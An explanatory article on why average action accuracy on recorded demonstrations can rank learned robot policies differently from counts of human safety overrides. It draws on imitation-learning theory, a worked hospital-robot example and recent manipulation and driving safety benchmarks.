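# Counting Expert Overrides as a Safety Measure for Learned Robot Policies, Compared with Average Accuracy

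## Learned robot policies, human overrides and average accuracy

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In a learned policy, that program is a neural network that gets its behaviour from data instead of from an engineer's rules. Developers can score such a policy by its average accuracy or by its override count, and the two scores do not always favour the same policy. Average accuracy measures how often the policy does the right thing, either step by step or over whole tasks. An override count measures how often a human supervisor had to take control from the policy, and it can serve as a measure of safety when the supervisor did so to prevent harm.

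### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Many current robot policies come from imitation learning. A human expert performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's action at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment is close to the expert's action. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reduces this to using camera images and joint readings to predict what the demonstrator did next. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the developer collects the demonstrations once and trains on them as on any other set of labelled examples.

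In an early self-driving example of this procedure, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind a windscreen and recorded video together with the driver's steering. By March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. To teach lane following, they kept only the footage in which the driver stayed in a lane and sampled it at ten frames a second. They then trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to minimise the squared difference between its steering command and the driver's, without labelling road edges for it. They also added shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds, because good driving alone contains too few examples of recovery, and without them the car slowly drifts off the road.

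Such drift appears only when the policy runs in closed loop. In a test on recorded data, the developer shows the policy a moment from the expert's run, notes the action it proposes, and moves on to the next recorded moment, so a bad proposal at step 40 has no effect on step 41. In closed loop, the robot carries out the action, which changes where it is and what it sees, and the policy has to continue from there. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, organise their survey of the field around this cycle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a test on recorded data scores the policy in states that the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in states that its own actions led to.

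### Two forms of average accuracy

Action agreement is the share of recorded steps on which the policy's action matches the expert's. If a test set has 10,000 steps and the policy picks the expert's action on 9,950 of them, its action agreement is 99.5%. This works when the robot chooses from a short list, such as left, right, straight on and stop. A steering angle or a joint position will almost never match exactly, so for continuous actions developers report the average action error instead:

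average action error = mean of |policy's action − expert's action|

Cowling computes this for a small six-jointed arm. The mean covers all scored video frames, the steps the arm would execute before planning again, and the six joints. Every frame has the same weight, whether the arm is moving through empty air or closing its gripper.

Success rate is the share of attempts, called episodes or rollouts, in which the robot completes the task. Cowling's arm had 30 seconds to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket, with the ball starting in one of ten standard positions. According to *RoboGrade* (2026), success rate is the usual score for robots that handle objects. *RoboGrade* is a benchmark that measures execution quality because success rate leaves so much out. Two successful runs may differ in what the robot damaged, how badly, and how many times it had to try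 again.

These scores are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Cowling could score one finished model of the fastest type on all 13,372 held-out frames in about three minutes on a single workstation, whereas each rollout on the real arm took minutes of somebody's attention and a manual reset. Real attempts also use up equipment and energy, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a failed one may break something. Recorded data stay the same, so a developer can rerun the comparison and expect very nearly the same number. No supervisor has to judge whether a situation was becoming dangerous, because the computer only subtracts one action from another.

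Success rate takes more work to measure, because the robot has to run. A simulator removes most of that work. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their laundry-folding model on a benchmark of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, where it succeeded in 88.4% of attempts under fixed starting conditions. With a real robot, someone must still judge whether each attempt succeeded, but this is usually easy. When Cowling checked 1,340 outcome labels against the camera recordings, 27 needed correcting.

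### What an override looks like

A supervisor with a remote control might follow a delivery robot down a hospital corridor. If the robot fails to turn left at the end and continues towards an open stairwell, the supervisor takes control, stops it, steers it into the turn and hands control back to the policy. This counts as one override, however long the supervisor holds the controls. Researchers also use "intervention", "takeover" or "disengagement" for the same or nearly the same event.

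When the supervisor stepped in, the robot was still on level floor and had touched nobody. If the supervisor needs one second to react, during which the robot travels a metre, and the robot needs another metre to brake, the supervisor can stop it in time when it is three metres from the stairs. At a metre and a half, the supervisor can't count on stopping it, even though it is still clear of the stairs. The robot is then in a vulnerable state, meaning that no harm has happened yet but nobody can reliably prevent it. Where this state begins depends on the robot's speed, its brakes and the person watching. A safety override is one that keeps the robot from entering this state.

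Many overrides are not responses to danger. The same robot may stop behind a parked bed and wait until the supervisor steers it round. The supervisor presses the same button as at a stairwell and the log gains the same entry, but nobody was in danger. In an experiment for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. Operators who train the desktop robot in *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) step in when it stalls or makes a mistake as well as when it becomes unsafe. People may also override a robot because of personal taste. In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a self-driving wheelchair whose user may take over whenever the chair's driving does not suit them, and they give distance from the kerb and a comfortable speed as examples of what users care about.

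The override rate that matters for safety is therefore the number of safety overrides divided by exposure, which may be hours, kilometres or episodes. A raw count of button presses is not a safety measure because it neither separates out safety overrides nor adjusts for exposure.

### Overrides as a measurement and as training data

Road testing is one source of the practice of counting overrides. A test car carries a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over, and the developer notes how often that happens. Bojarski and colleagues first did this without a driver. They ran their network in a simulator over recorded routes of about 100 miles, and whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the program logged an intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and converted the count into a percentage:

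autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy score of 90%. The road tests directly measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That share was about 98% on a typical trip in New Jersey. The car also drove ten miles of a divided highway without an intervention.

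Other studies measured interventions by distance. A mail-delivery vehicle on the UC San Diego campus needed its safety driver to intervene every 380 metres on average, and each intervention lasted 23 metres, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020). By then, California required manufacturers testing on its public roads to report disengagements yearly, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020).

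The practice also comes partly from how policies are trained. Behavioural cloning gives the policy few examples of the situations that its own mistakes lead to. An earlier remedy, DAgger (short for "data aggregation"), runs the current policy, collects the expert's preferred action in the states the policy visits, adds these to the training data and trains again. This is awkward with a human expert because the original scheme makes a weighted random choice at every step between giving control to the policy and giving it to the expert. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time experiences this as lag and may overcorrect.

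In *HG-DAgger* ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the expert decide when to take over from the policy. The policy drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then brings the car back to a safe and stable position and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tried this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars roughly 30 metres apart. They began with 10,000 labelled actions from ordinary demonstrations and added 2,000 in each of four further rounds. A fifth round added fewer because the policy by then stayed out of unsafe regions without help. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road, while a policy trained by behavioural cloning collided once and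 left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider the test too small to be statistically meaningful. They also remark that a car on a clear patch of road may already be in a "region of inevitable collision", which is close to the idea of a vulnerable state.

Human-gated training is still used. Su and colleagues collect corrections this way while their robot folds laundry, and treat a falling intervention rate as a practical sign of whether more corrections are worth collecting. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) also pair each correction to a sidewalk delivery robot with the action the policy had proposed, and train the policy to prefer the correction.

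Expert overrides can be used both to train a policy and to measure its safety. Training uses what the expert did after taking over, so an override that frees a stuck robot is as useful as one at the top of the stairs, and a cautious operator who steps in early supplies more examples. A safety measure depends on how often the expert had to step in and why, so early takeovers inflate the count. The policy must also stay fixed during the count, because a rate averaged over five rounds of retraining does not describe any single policy. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also train on the stretches without an override, as evidence that the policy was doing well enough. In a measurement, those stretches provide the exposure by which the override count is divided.

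Many projects use overrides both to train a policy and to evaluate it. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a person follow a small wheeled robot along 17.4 km of pavement and disengage it 1,926 times, then trained a network to predict which actions lead to a disengagement so that the robot could avoid them. On 2.3 km of new pavement, their robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for one trained by behavioural cloning. The person stepped in both when the robot was approaching a failure and when it had already hit something or rolled into the street, so the disengagement count combines harm prevented with harm that had already occurred.

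Huang and colleagues trained their wheelchair on 1,117 takeovers, totalling less than half an hour of driving. The mean distance between takeovers rose from 29.2 to 57.4 metres, which is equivalent to a fall from about 55 takeovers to 28 over a 1.61 km route. Because users could take over for comfort, this shows that the chair suited them better and perhaps that it was safer. Any count of takeovers also depends on the supervisor stepping in when needed. Gao and colleagues warn that intervening less may lower costs but makes the robot less safe if necessary help is withheld.

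### Policy A and Policy B

Suppose the hospital has two policies for its corridor robot. On the same recorded runs, Policy A picks the expert's action on 99.5% of steps and Policy B on 95.0%. The robot then works for ten hours under each policy, in the same corridors and with the same supervisor walking behind. The supervisor makes 12 safety overrides under Policy A and 4 under Policy B.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
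|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Safety overrides in 10 hours | 12 | 4 |
| Average time per override | 50 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

A makes a tenth as many errors as B when judged by agreement, but it needs three times as many overrides, which leaves open which policy is safer. The choice of unit can nearly hide the difference in overrides. At six seconds per intervention, the autonomy formula gives 99.80% for A and 99.93% for B, and a reader would probably consider the two about equal.

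## Why the more accurate policy can need more overrides

Policy A is more accurate than Policy B but needs more overrides. Action agreement gives every mistake on the recorded runs the same weight, while the override count rises only when a mistake would have taken the running robot into a vulnerable state. A policy that makes few mistakes can therefore still need many overrides if those mistakes would lead to vulnerable states.

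### The two scores as weighted sums

A state, in this calculation, is the robot's situation at one step: its position, its speed and what is near it. Let e(s) be the chance that the policy makes a mistake in state s, meaning that it picks a different action from the expert. The average error on recorded data, which is 100% minus the action agreement, is then

average error = sum over all states of f(s) × e(s)

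where f(s) is the share of recorded steps that fall in state s. If 30% of the recorded steps show an empty corridor, behaviour in empty corridors determines 30% of the score.

The expected number of safety overrides is a different sum:

expected overrides per episode = sum over all states of n(s) × e(s) × v(s)

Here n(s) is the average number of times per episode that the robot reaches state s under this policy, and v(s) is the chance that a mistake in s would lead to a vulnerable state if nobody intervened. The formula assumes an ideal supervisor who takes over exactly when the robot is about to enter a vulnerable state.

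The expert's driving determines f(s), so f(s) is the same for every policy, while n(s) depends on where each policy takes the robot. The average error also leaves out v(s), the danger of a mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a similar sum in a proof. The sum gives a policy's extra cost relative to the expert, and it runs over the states the policy itself reaches. Each action's weight is the amount it would add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A mistake the expert can undo within a few steps adds little, while one the expert can't undo may add to the cost of every remaining step. The weight v(s) is a coarser version of the same idea.

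Replacing f(s) with n(s) would not be enough without v(s). Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. A policy trained only to agree with the expert, even in the states it reaches itself, might learn to drive straight over the edge. After that, the expert would just go straight, which is easy to copy, so the agreement would be excellent. Their remedy is to train on an estimate of each action's total future cost, which is very high for an action after which even the expert could not avoid a crash.

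### The figures for Policy A and Policy B

Suppose the ten-hour trial consists of 100 deliveries of six minutes each, and each delivery has 1,000 steps at which the policy chooses an action. Two of those steps are critical, for example the turn before the stairwell and the moment when someone walks out of a side room. At these steps v(s) is 1, because a mistake always leads into a vulnerable state unless the supervisor takes over. At the other 998 steps a mistake never does, so v(s) is 0. The recorded runs contain critical steps in the same proportion.

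| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on harmless steps | 0.5% | 5% |
| Error rate on critical steps | 6% | 2% |
| Harmless errors per episode | 998 × 0.005 = 4.99 | 998 × 0.05 = 49.90 |
| Critical errors per episode | 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 |
| All errors per episode | 5.11 | 49.94 |
| Action agreement | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Expected overrides in 100 episodes | 12 | 4 |

These are expected counts, and chance would move the result of any one trial up or down.

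Action agreement depends very little on how a policy performs at the critical steps. If Policy A failed at every critical step, its agreement would fall from 99.49% to 99.30%, still more than four points above Policy B's, but its overrides would rise from 12 to 200.

B keeps its advantage only if the errors treated as harmless almost never lead into a vulnerable state. B makes about 45 more of these errors per episode than A, so if one in 560 led into such a state, the two policies would need the same number of overrides. At one in 100, B would need about 54 overrides and A about 17. The agreement figures do not depend on v(s), so they cannot be used to determine which case applies.

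### Mistakes at rare critical steps

The example assumes that danger is concentrated in a few steps, as it is in many robot tasks. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, call a state non-critical if a large set of actions there all lead to nearly the best achievable result. A robot arm that is still far from an object can approach it in many ways and still pick it up. It has to be exact only when it closes its gripper, because it could then drop and break the object. In navigation, the exact heading hardly matters in a wide tunnel but does matter in a narrow doorway. Their definition concerns success at the task, so a state where a wrong turn leads to a dead end could be critical without being dangerous.

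The same contrast appeared when Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. Driving through the tip of the corner only modestly changed the quantities their program calculated for each possible path, but it was catastrophic for safety.

A policy may also do worse at critical steps than elsewhere because it has learned to repeat its previous action. Demonstrators usually go on doing what they were doing a moment ago, so repetition fits most of the data, but it fails when something changes. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), such a "copycat" policy has low error on both training and held-out data, but usually brakes late or not at all when a pedestrian appears.

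In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) estimate when training will produce a copycat. They call a step a changepoint if the expert's action there can't be guessed from the expert's earlier actions. They assume that the copycat has an error of 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere, so its average error equals the share of changepoints in the data. A policy that drives well will also have some error, because demonstrations are noisy and training is imperfect. If that error is 0.5% and changepoints make up 0.2% of the data, the copycat has the lower average error, and a training procedure that minimises average error will favour it. With plenty of data, the same holds for held-out runs, so testing on them doesn't expose the problem. Wen and colleagues say that the argument is not fully rigorous, but it explains why A's pattern of errors is plausible.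 They propose giving changepoints more weight in training, which brings the first sum closer to the second.

Collecting more demonstrations may not help. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that ordinary driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, plus a long tail of complex reactions to rare events. As the dataset grows, examples of the simple behaviours accumulate faster than examples of the rare reactions, and the researchers found that driving performance can even get worse.

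### Errors that compound in closed loop

In closed loop, a mistake may take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where the policy is more likely to make another. This is compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for a policy trained in the ordinary way worsens with the square of the task's length. As Ross and colleagues state the result,

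cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

where T is the number of steps, ε is the average error in the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and after that mistake it may go on paying for up to T more steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the learner's inability to get back on track.

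For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error of 0.5%, the bound T² × ε is 5,000. The cost can't exceed 1,000 in any case, so the bound guarantees nothing for A, which has 99.5% agreement. For the bound to limit the extra cost to 10, a policy would need 99.999% agreement.

Real policies often do much better than the bound, but Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence's length. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If it always receives the correct previous item and is wrong 0.5% of the time, it makes about 5 mistakes in 1,000 predictions. If it must use its own previous prediction instead, it makes about 450, according to Kääriäinen's formula.

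Compounding can also make the policy with the lower average error need more overrides. Suppose one policy steers the robot a centimetre too far to the right at every step, while another alternates between three centimetres too far to the right and three too far to the left. The first has a third of the average error. If neither corrects its position, the first is a metre off course after 100 steps, while the second is never off by more than three centimetres. In a supervised trial, the expert would take over from the first policy before the robot hit the wall and steer back to the middle of the corridor, where the drift would start again, so the policy's small errors raise n(s) for the states beside the wall.

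The theory is even less favourable for continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error in closed loop can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data. In their main theorem, the error grows by about 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This is surprising because they assume a stable system, in which disturbances die away exponentially both when the robot is left alone and when the expert controls it. The quadratic bound doesn't help because it requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which a policy with continuous actions almost never does.

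The proof uses two robots that respond differently to the same commands, each with an expert suited to it. The demonstrations aren't enough to tell which robot the policy will control. Doing nothing would be stable on both robots, but it would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of the robots, and small errors will then grow.

This is a worst case, and it applies to simple policies, meaning ones whose action varies smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that other designs can avoid it, including action chunking and diffusion policies. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps.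 Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the problem. If the system is already unstable, however, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy now uses action chunking. They confirm that chunking reduces compounding error, and find that on many tasks, choosing one action at a time from a slightly old observation helps a policy as much as chunking does. So the exponential result is a poor forecast for current robots.

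A learned policy's errors do not always fade by themselves. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) added a small error to one action, about as large as the policy's usual error, and followed its effect for up to 24 steps in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. In most states, the measured effect was too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or decay. In the rest, the error grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned clear growth into clear decay.

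### Dangerous states missing from the test data

A competent expert keeps the robot away from the stairs, so the recorded runs may contain no step at which the robot is two metres away and heading towards them. For such a state f(s) is zero, so the policy's action there does not affect its agreement figure. If the hospital's recordings lacked the two critical steps, A would still score 99.5% and B 95.0%, and further testing on those recordings would not uncover A's weakness. A larger test set from the same expert would reduce the statistical noise in the agreement figure but leave this gap in place.

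Behavioural cloning trains on data that, like the test, omits the states a policy reaches after drifting away from the expert's demonstrations. As Goyal observes, this training constrains little of what the policy does there. The policy's behaviour is therefore least predictable in the states that the test omits.

Recorded data can lack rare situations even when the robot stays on course. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, describe a junction where nearly all recorded cars go straight on. A policy can score well on ordinary test data there by extending the car's recent motion, because most test cars also go straight on. If it later has to turn, it may produce an unreasonable path. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test in which the car starts from a recorded scene but receives a new destination, which may require it to turn left or right,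 change lane or go straight on. This test supplies some of the missing states, but the developer still has to think of the right ones, whereas a closed-loop trial includes whatever states the policy's own actions lead to.

### Harmless differences from the expert

Besides giving too little weight to some mistakes, the average counts differences that should not be treated as mistakes. Suppose B slows down at every door and the expert does not. If the robot spends 50 of its 1,000 steps beside doors, this habit alone would account for all five points of agreement that B has lost. A supervisor walking behind the robot would have no reason to intervene, and might prefer B's way of driving.

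The reasoning behind *Expert Intervention Learning* makes this precise. Spencer and colleagues start from the fact that people can often do a task in several ways and do not much care which one the robot uses. They model the supervisor with three rules:

- The expert regards some combinations of state and action as good enough.
- While the robot stays among them, the expert leaves it alone, even if its actions differ from what the expert would have done.
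- As soon as the robot leaves them, the expert takes over and brings it back.

Under these rules, a stretch without an override counts in the policy's favour because the expert was free to step in and didn't. B's 50 slow steps are therefore acceptable, though action agreement counts each one as an error.

The inference has limits, and Spencer and colleagues don't treat everything before a takeover as good. With their small car, they marked the last 15 steps before each intervention, about three metres of driving, as bad, because the policy had already been planning the bad move for that long.

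"Good enough" also depends on who is supervising. In a simulation that varied how bad an action had to be before the expert intervened, a very strict expert accepted nothing the robot did and drove the whole way, while a very lenient one almost never intervened and let the robot do nearly anything. An hour without overrides under a lenient or distracted supervisor is therefore weak evidence of safety, and A and B are comparable only because the same person supervised both.

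### The policy that stands still

A low override count can be as misleading as a high agreement score. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging bay delivers nothing, but it needs no safety overrides because it can't roll down the stairs. In the second sum, n(s) is zero for every critical state, so the robot's expected number of safety overrides over ten hours is zero, which is lower than for A or B.

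Codevilla and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in trained driving policies, which they call the "inertia problem." In the training data, a stopped car, for instance at a red light, nearly always stays stopped at the next moment. The policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a failure as inertia when the car runs out of time and has not moved for the last eight seconds.

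Such a policy can also have excellent action agreement. Wen and colleagues give the example of a car that waits at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. On a recording of an expert driving this way, a policy that repeats the previous action makes one mistake, when the light changes. After that step, the expert's previous action is to accelerate, so the policy accelerates too. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action instead of the expert's, so it never moves. If the hospital's expert changed action at only 5 of 1,000 steps, a copying policy would agree with the expert 99.5% of the time, the same as Policy A. Started from rest, it would also need no safety overrides, and only its success rate of zero would show that the robot does nothing.

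The override rate also depends on whether exposure is measured in hours or kilometres. The motionless robot has a perfect rate per hour but no rate per kilometre, because it has covered no distance. A slow policy also looks better when overrides are counted per hour. If B covered half as much corridor in its ten hours as A did, its 4 overrides would be equivalent to 8 over A's distance.

### When the two scores agree

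The two scores must rank policies in the same order if two conditions hold. The recorded data must contain each state in the same proportion as every policy reaches it, and a mistake must be equally dangerous everywhere. With v standing for that constant danger, the second sum becomes

expected overrides per episode = number of steps × v × average error

so a policy with a tenth of the average error needs a tenth of the overrides. Kumar and colleagues use a simulated world that satisfies the second condition, a "cliffwalk" in which any wrong step means a fall. If the hospital corridor were like that, and the supervisor always put the robot back on the expert's path, A would need about 511 overrides in 100 episodes and B about 4,994. The more accurate policy would be much the safer one.

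The scores also agree, even if some mistakes are more dangerous than others, when both policies reach the same states equally often and one of them makes fewer mistakes in every state. A and B don't meet this condition, since A is better on harmless steps and B on critical ones. A developer can't tell from the two averages alone whether the condition holds, but can at least find out where it fails by splitting the recorded steps by situation and comparing the policies within each group.

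Even without these conditions, accuracy limits how many overrides a policy can need, provided that its error rate is measured on the states it reaches itself. Since v(s) is never more than 1, the expected number of overrides can't exceed the expected number of mistakes. At the error rates in the table, that limit is 5.11 per episode for A and 49.94 for B. The actual figures are 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B, so far below the limits that we can't use the limits to tell which policy needs more overrides.

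For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues give a condition under which a low error on recorded data does carry over to the running robot: the robot must be stable under the learned policy itself, and not only under the expert. The extra cost is then at most

C ÷ (1 − ρ) × (2 + L) × total action error in the expert's states

where ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step, C allows for some initial growth, and L describes how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30, however long the task lasts. To use this, a developer has to know that the policy keeps the robot stable, which recorded data can't establish. The guarantee also covers only costs that change gradually with the robot's state and action, and at the top of a staircase a few centimetres separate no harm from a fall.

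## What experiments show about accuracy, success and safety

Policies A and B are invented, and the gap between them depends on error rates chosen for the example, but researchers have tested parts of the argument on real policies. Some have compared action error with task success, and others have compared task success with safety. Few have counted human overrides, so most of the evidence about safety comes from collisions and broken safety rules.

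### Action error and success on a robot arm

Cowling tested whether policies with low error on recorded data also succeed on the robot by training four types of policy on the ball-picking task, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained networks. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on two versions of the recordings, one complete and one without the pause before the demonstrator's first movement, so there were five groups of policies to rank. Cowling then scored 82 trained models on 25 demonstrations kept out of training and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the arm.

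Among models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with higher error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90; if lower error reliably meant more success, it would be close to −1. Diffusion Policy trained on the complete recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. With only five groups, a random order would give a correlation of +0.90 or more about once in 24 tries, so the reason for the correlation matters more than its exact value.

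In 96% of its rollouts, this version of Diffusion Policy never moved the arm from its rest position. Cowling compares this to the inertia problem in driving. The complete recordings begin with a pause, when the arm should hold still. The demonstrator always moved eventually, so error on the held-out frames does not capture a policy's failure to start. When Cowling cut out the pause and retrained, matched models went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, although their error looked slightly worse. Lighting also had an effect. The room was dimmer than during the recordings, and in brighter light the models trained on complete recordings started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2.

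SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of its rollouts, so starting can be analysed separately from what came afterwards. Across the SmolVLA models, error correlated weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18) but strongly with success among the rollouts that did start (−0.81). Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations had errors within about 1% of each other, but they started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Part of the −0.81 correlation may reflect the amount of training data, because models trained on more demonstrations had both lower error and more success. Among models of the same type trained on the same number of demonstrations, error did not predict which would do better.

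Cowling warns that the ranking across policy types is not entirely fair. Each policy's error covers the steps it carries out before planning again: 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Predictions get worse further into the future, so the test was easier for Diffusion Policy than for ACT. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 were tested over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Once the arm had started, the success rates were 71% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from failures to start.

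These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, and they concern success more than safety, because a motionless arm needs no safety overrides. Still, Cowling's experiment shows that a policy can have a low average error and fail the task, if the recordings never include the situation in which it fails. Cowling also cites a 2026 paper, *Critical Interval MSE*, which found that action error tracks success better when it is measured only over the task-critical parts of a demonstration. This fits the earlier argument that mistakes matter at only a few steps.

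### Action error and driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared two simulated driving policies with similar average error. On a plot of steering over time, neither looked clearly better. One completed most of its trials, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. That policy had made one large, brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

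That work considered only steering and success rate in the simplest towns of the CARLA driving simulator. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison on 36 longer routes, averaging 1.5 km, and also counted collisions, missed red lights and other infractions. They found an even weaker correlation between error on recorded data and driving performance.

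Aich and colleagues then looked for a better way to use recorded data. They ran each recorded moment through the network several times with random units switched off, and used the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Instead of weighting all errors equally, as an ordinary average does, they gave errors more weight where the network was uncertain, because they expected failures to happen in rare or difficult situations. This improved the correlation with simulated driving by more than 13% over earlier scores, and by more on a small real car. However, the weights depend on uncertainty rather than danger, so the method can give too little weight to a dangerous error that the network makes confidently.

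### Successes that break safety rules

Success rate is at least measured by running the robot, so it includes failures to start and errors that build up in closed loop. In 2026, several teams tested whether it also indicates safety for vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Most tests ran in simulators, where a program can read every position and contact force and check each episode against written safety rules.

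*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added such rules to two existing task collections, LIBERO for tabletops and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens. An episode counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object the robot should leave alone moves more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees. The program applies only the rules that make sense for a task, so it ignores tilt when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. The team ran 18 policies on LIBERO for 800 episodes each, and nine on RoboCasa-365 for 900 each.

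Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but each also broke a rule in 18–28% of episodes. GR00T-N1.7 and OpenVLA-7B resemble the case of A and B, with success in place of agreement. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes and OpenVLA-7B in 69.4%, but 72.0% of GR00T-N1.7's episodes were free of violations, compared with 77.4% of OpenVLA-7B's. In the kitchens, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% among five policies that faced the same starting conditions, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The policy with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine for safety.

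Success was still related to safety. Policies broke a rule in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones. Fan and colleagues also compared policies within each group of similar tasks and found a rank correlation of +0.34 between success and safety. With that correlation, choosing the policy with the higher success rate would give the safer one in about two comparisons out of three.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the rules. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. Either the task can hardly be done without the forbidden contact or the rule is too strict for it, and the counts alone don't show which. The policy rankings were more robust, usually changing little when the team made the thresholds moderately tighter or looser.

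*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 new tasks built around particular hazards. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. If the robot moves the can first, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and the episode counts as a success. A safe robot would move the bottle first. Other tasks test whether the robot carries a heavy object too close to something fragile, or leaves an object where it will roll away. After each success, the simulator runs for five more seconds to catch delayed accidents.

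Four policies attempted each task 30 times. Together they succeeded in 33.74% of episodes but succeeded safely in only 9.84%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Human reviewers watched 240 videos without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with about 96% of the violations the program had flagged, and the program had flagged about 99% of the violations they identified. Luo and colleagues designed every task so that at least one direct way of completing it is unsafe, so the 71% does not estimate how often these policies would cause harm in an ordinary kitchen, but it does show that they seldom avoided the hazard. Describing the hazard in the instruction reduced safe success to 5.91%.

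In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 200 household tasks and trained four policies on demonstrations that were both successful and safe. Depending on the policy, 6–21% of successful episodes still broke a safety rule. Two policies, based on π0 and π0.5, had almost the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but the first broke a rule in 23.8% of all episodes and the second in 17.5%.

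| Test | Number of tasks | Share of successes that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO tabletop tasks (Fan and colleagues) | 40 | 16–25%, depending on the policy |
| RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks (Fan and colleagues) | 18 | 38–56%, depending on the policy |
| Hazard tasks (Luo and colleagues) | 97 | 71% for four policies together |
| Household tasks (Peng and colleagues) | 200 | 6–21%, depending on the trained policy |

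The rules and tasks differ between rows, so the table does not show which collection of policies is safest. In every row, the successes include many episodes that someone in the room might have wanted to stop.

### Violations per opportunity

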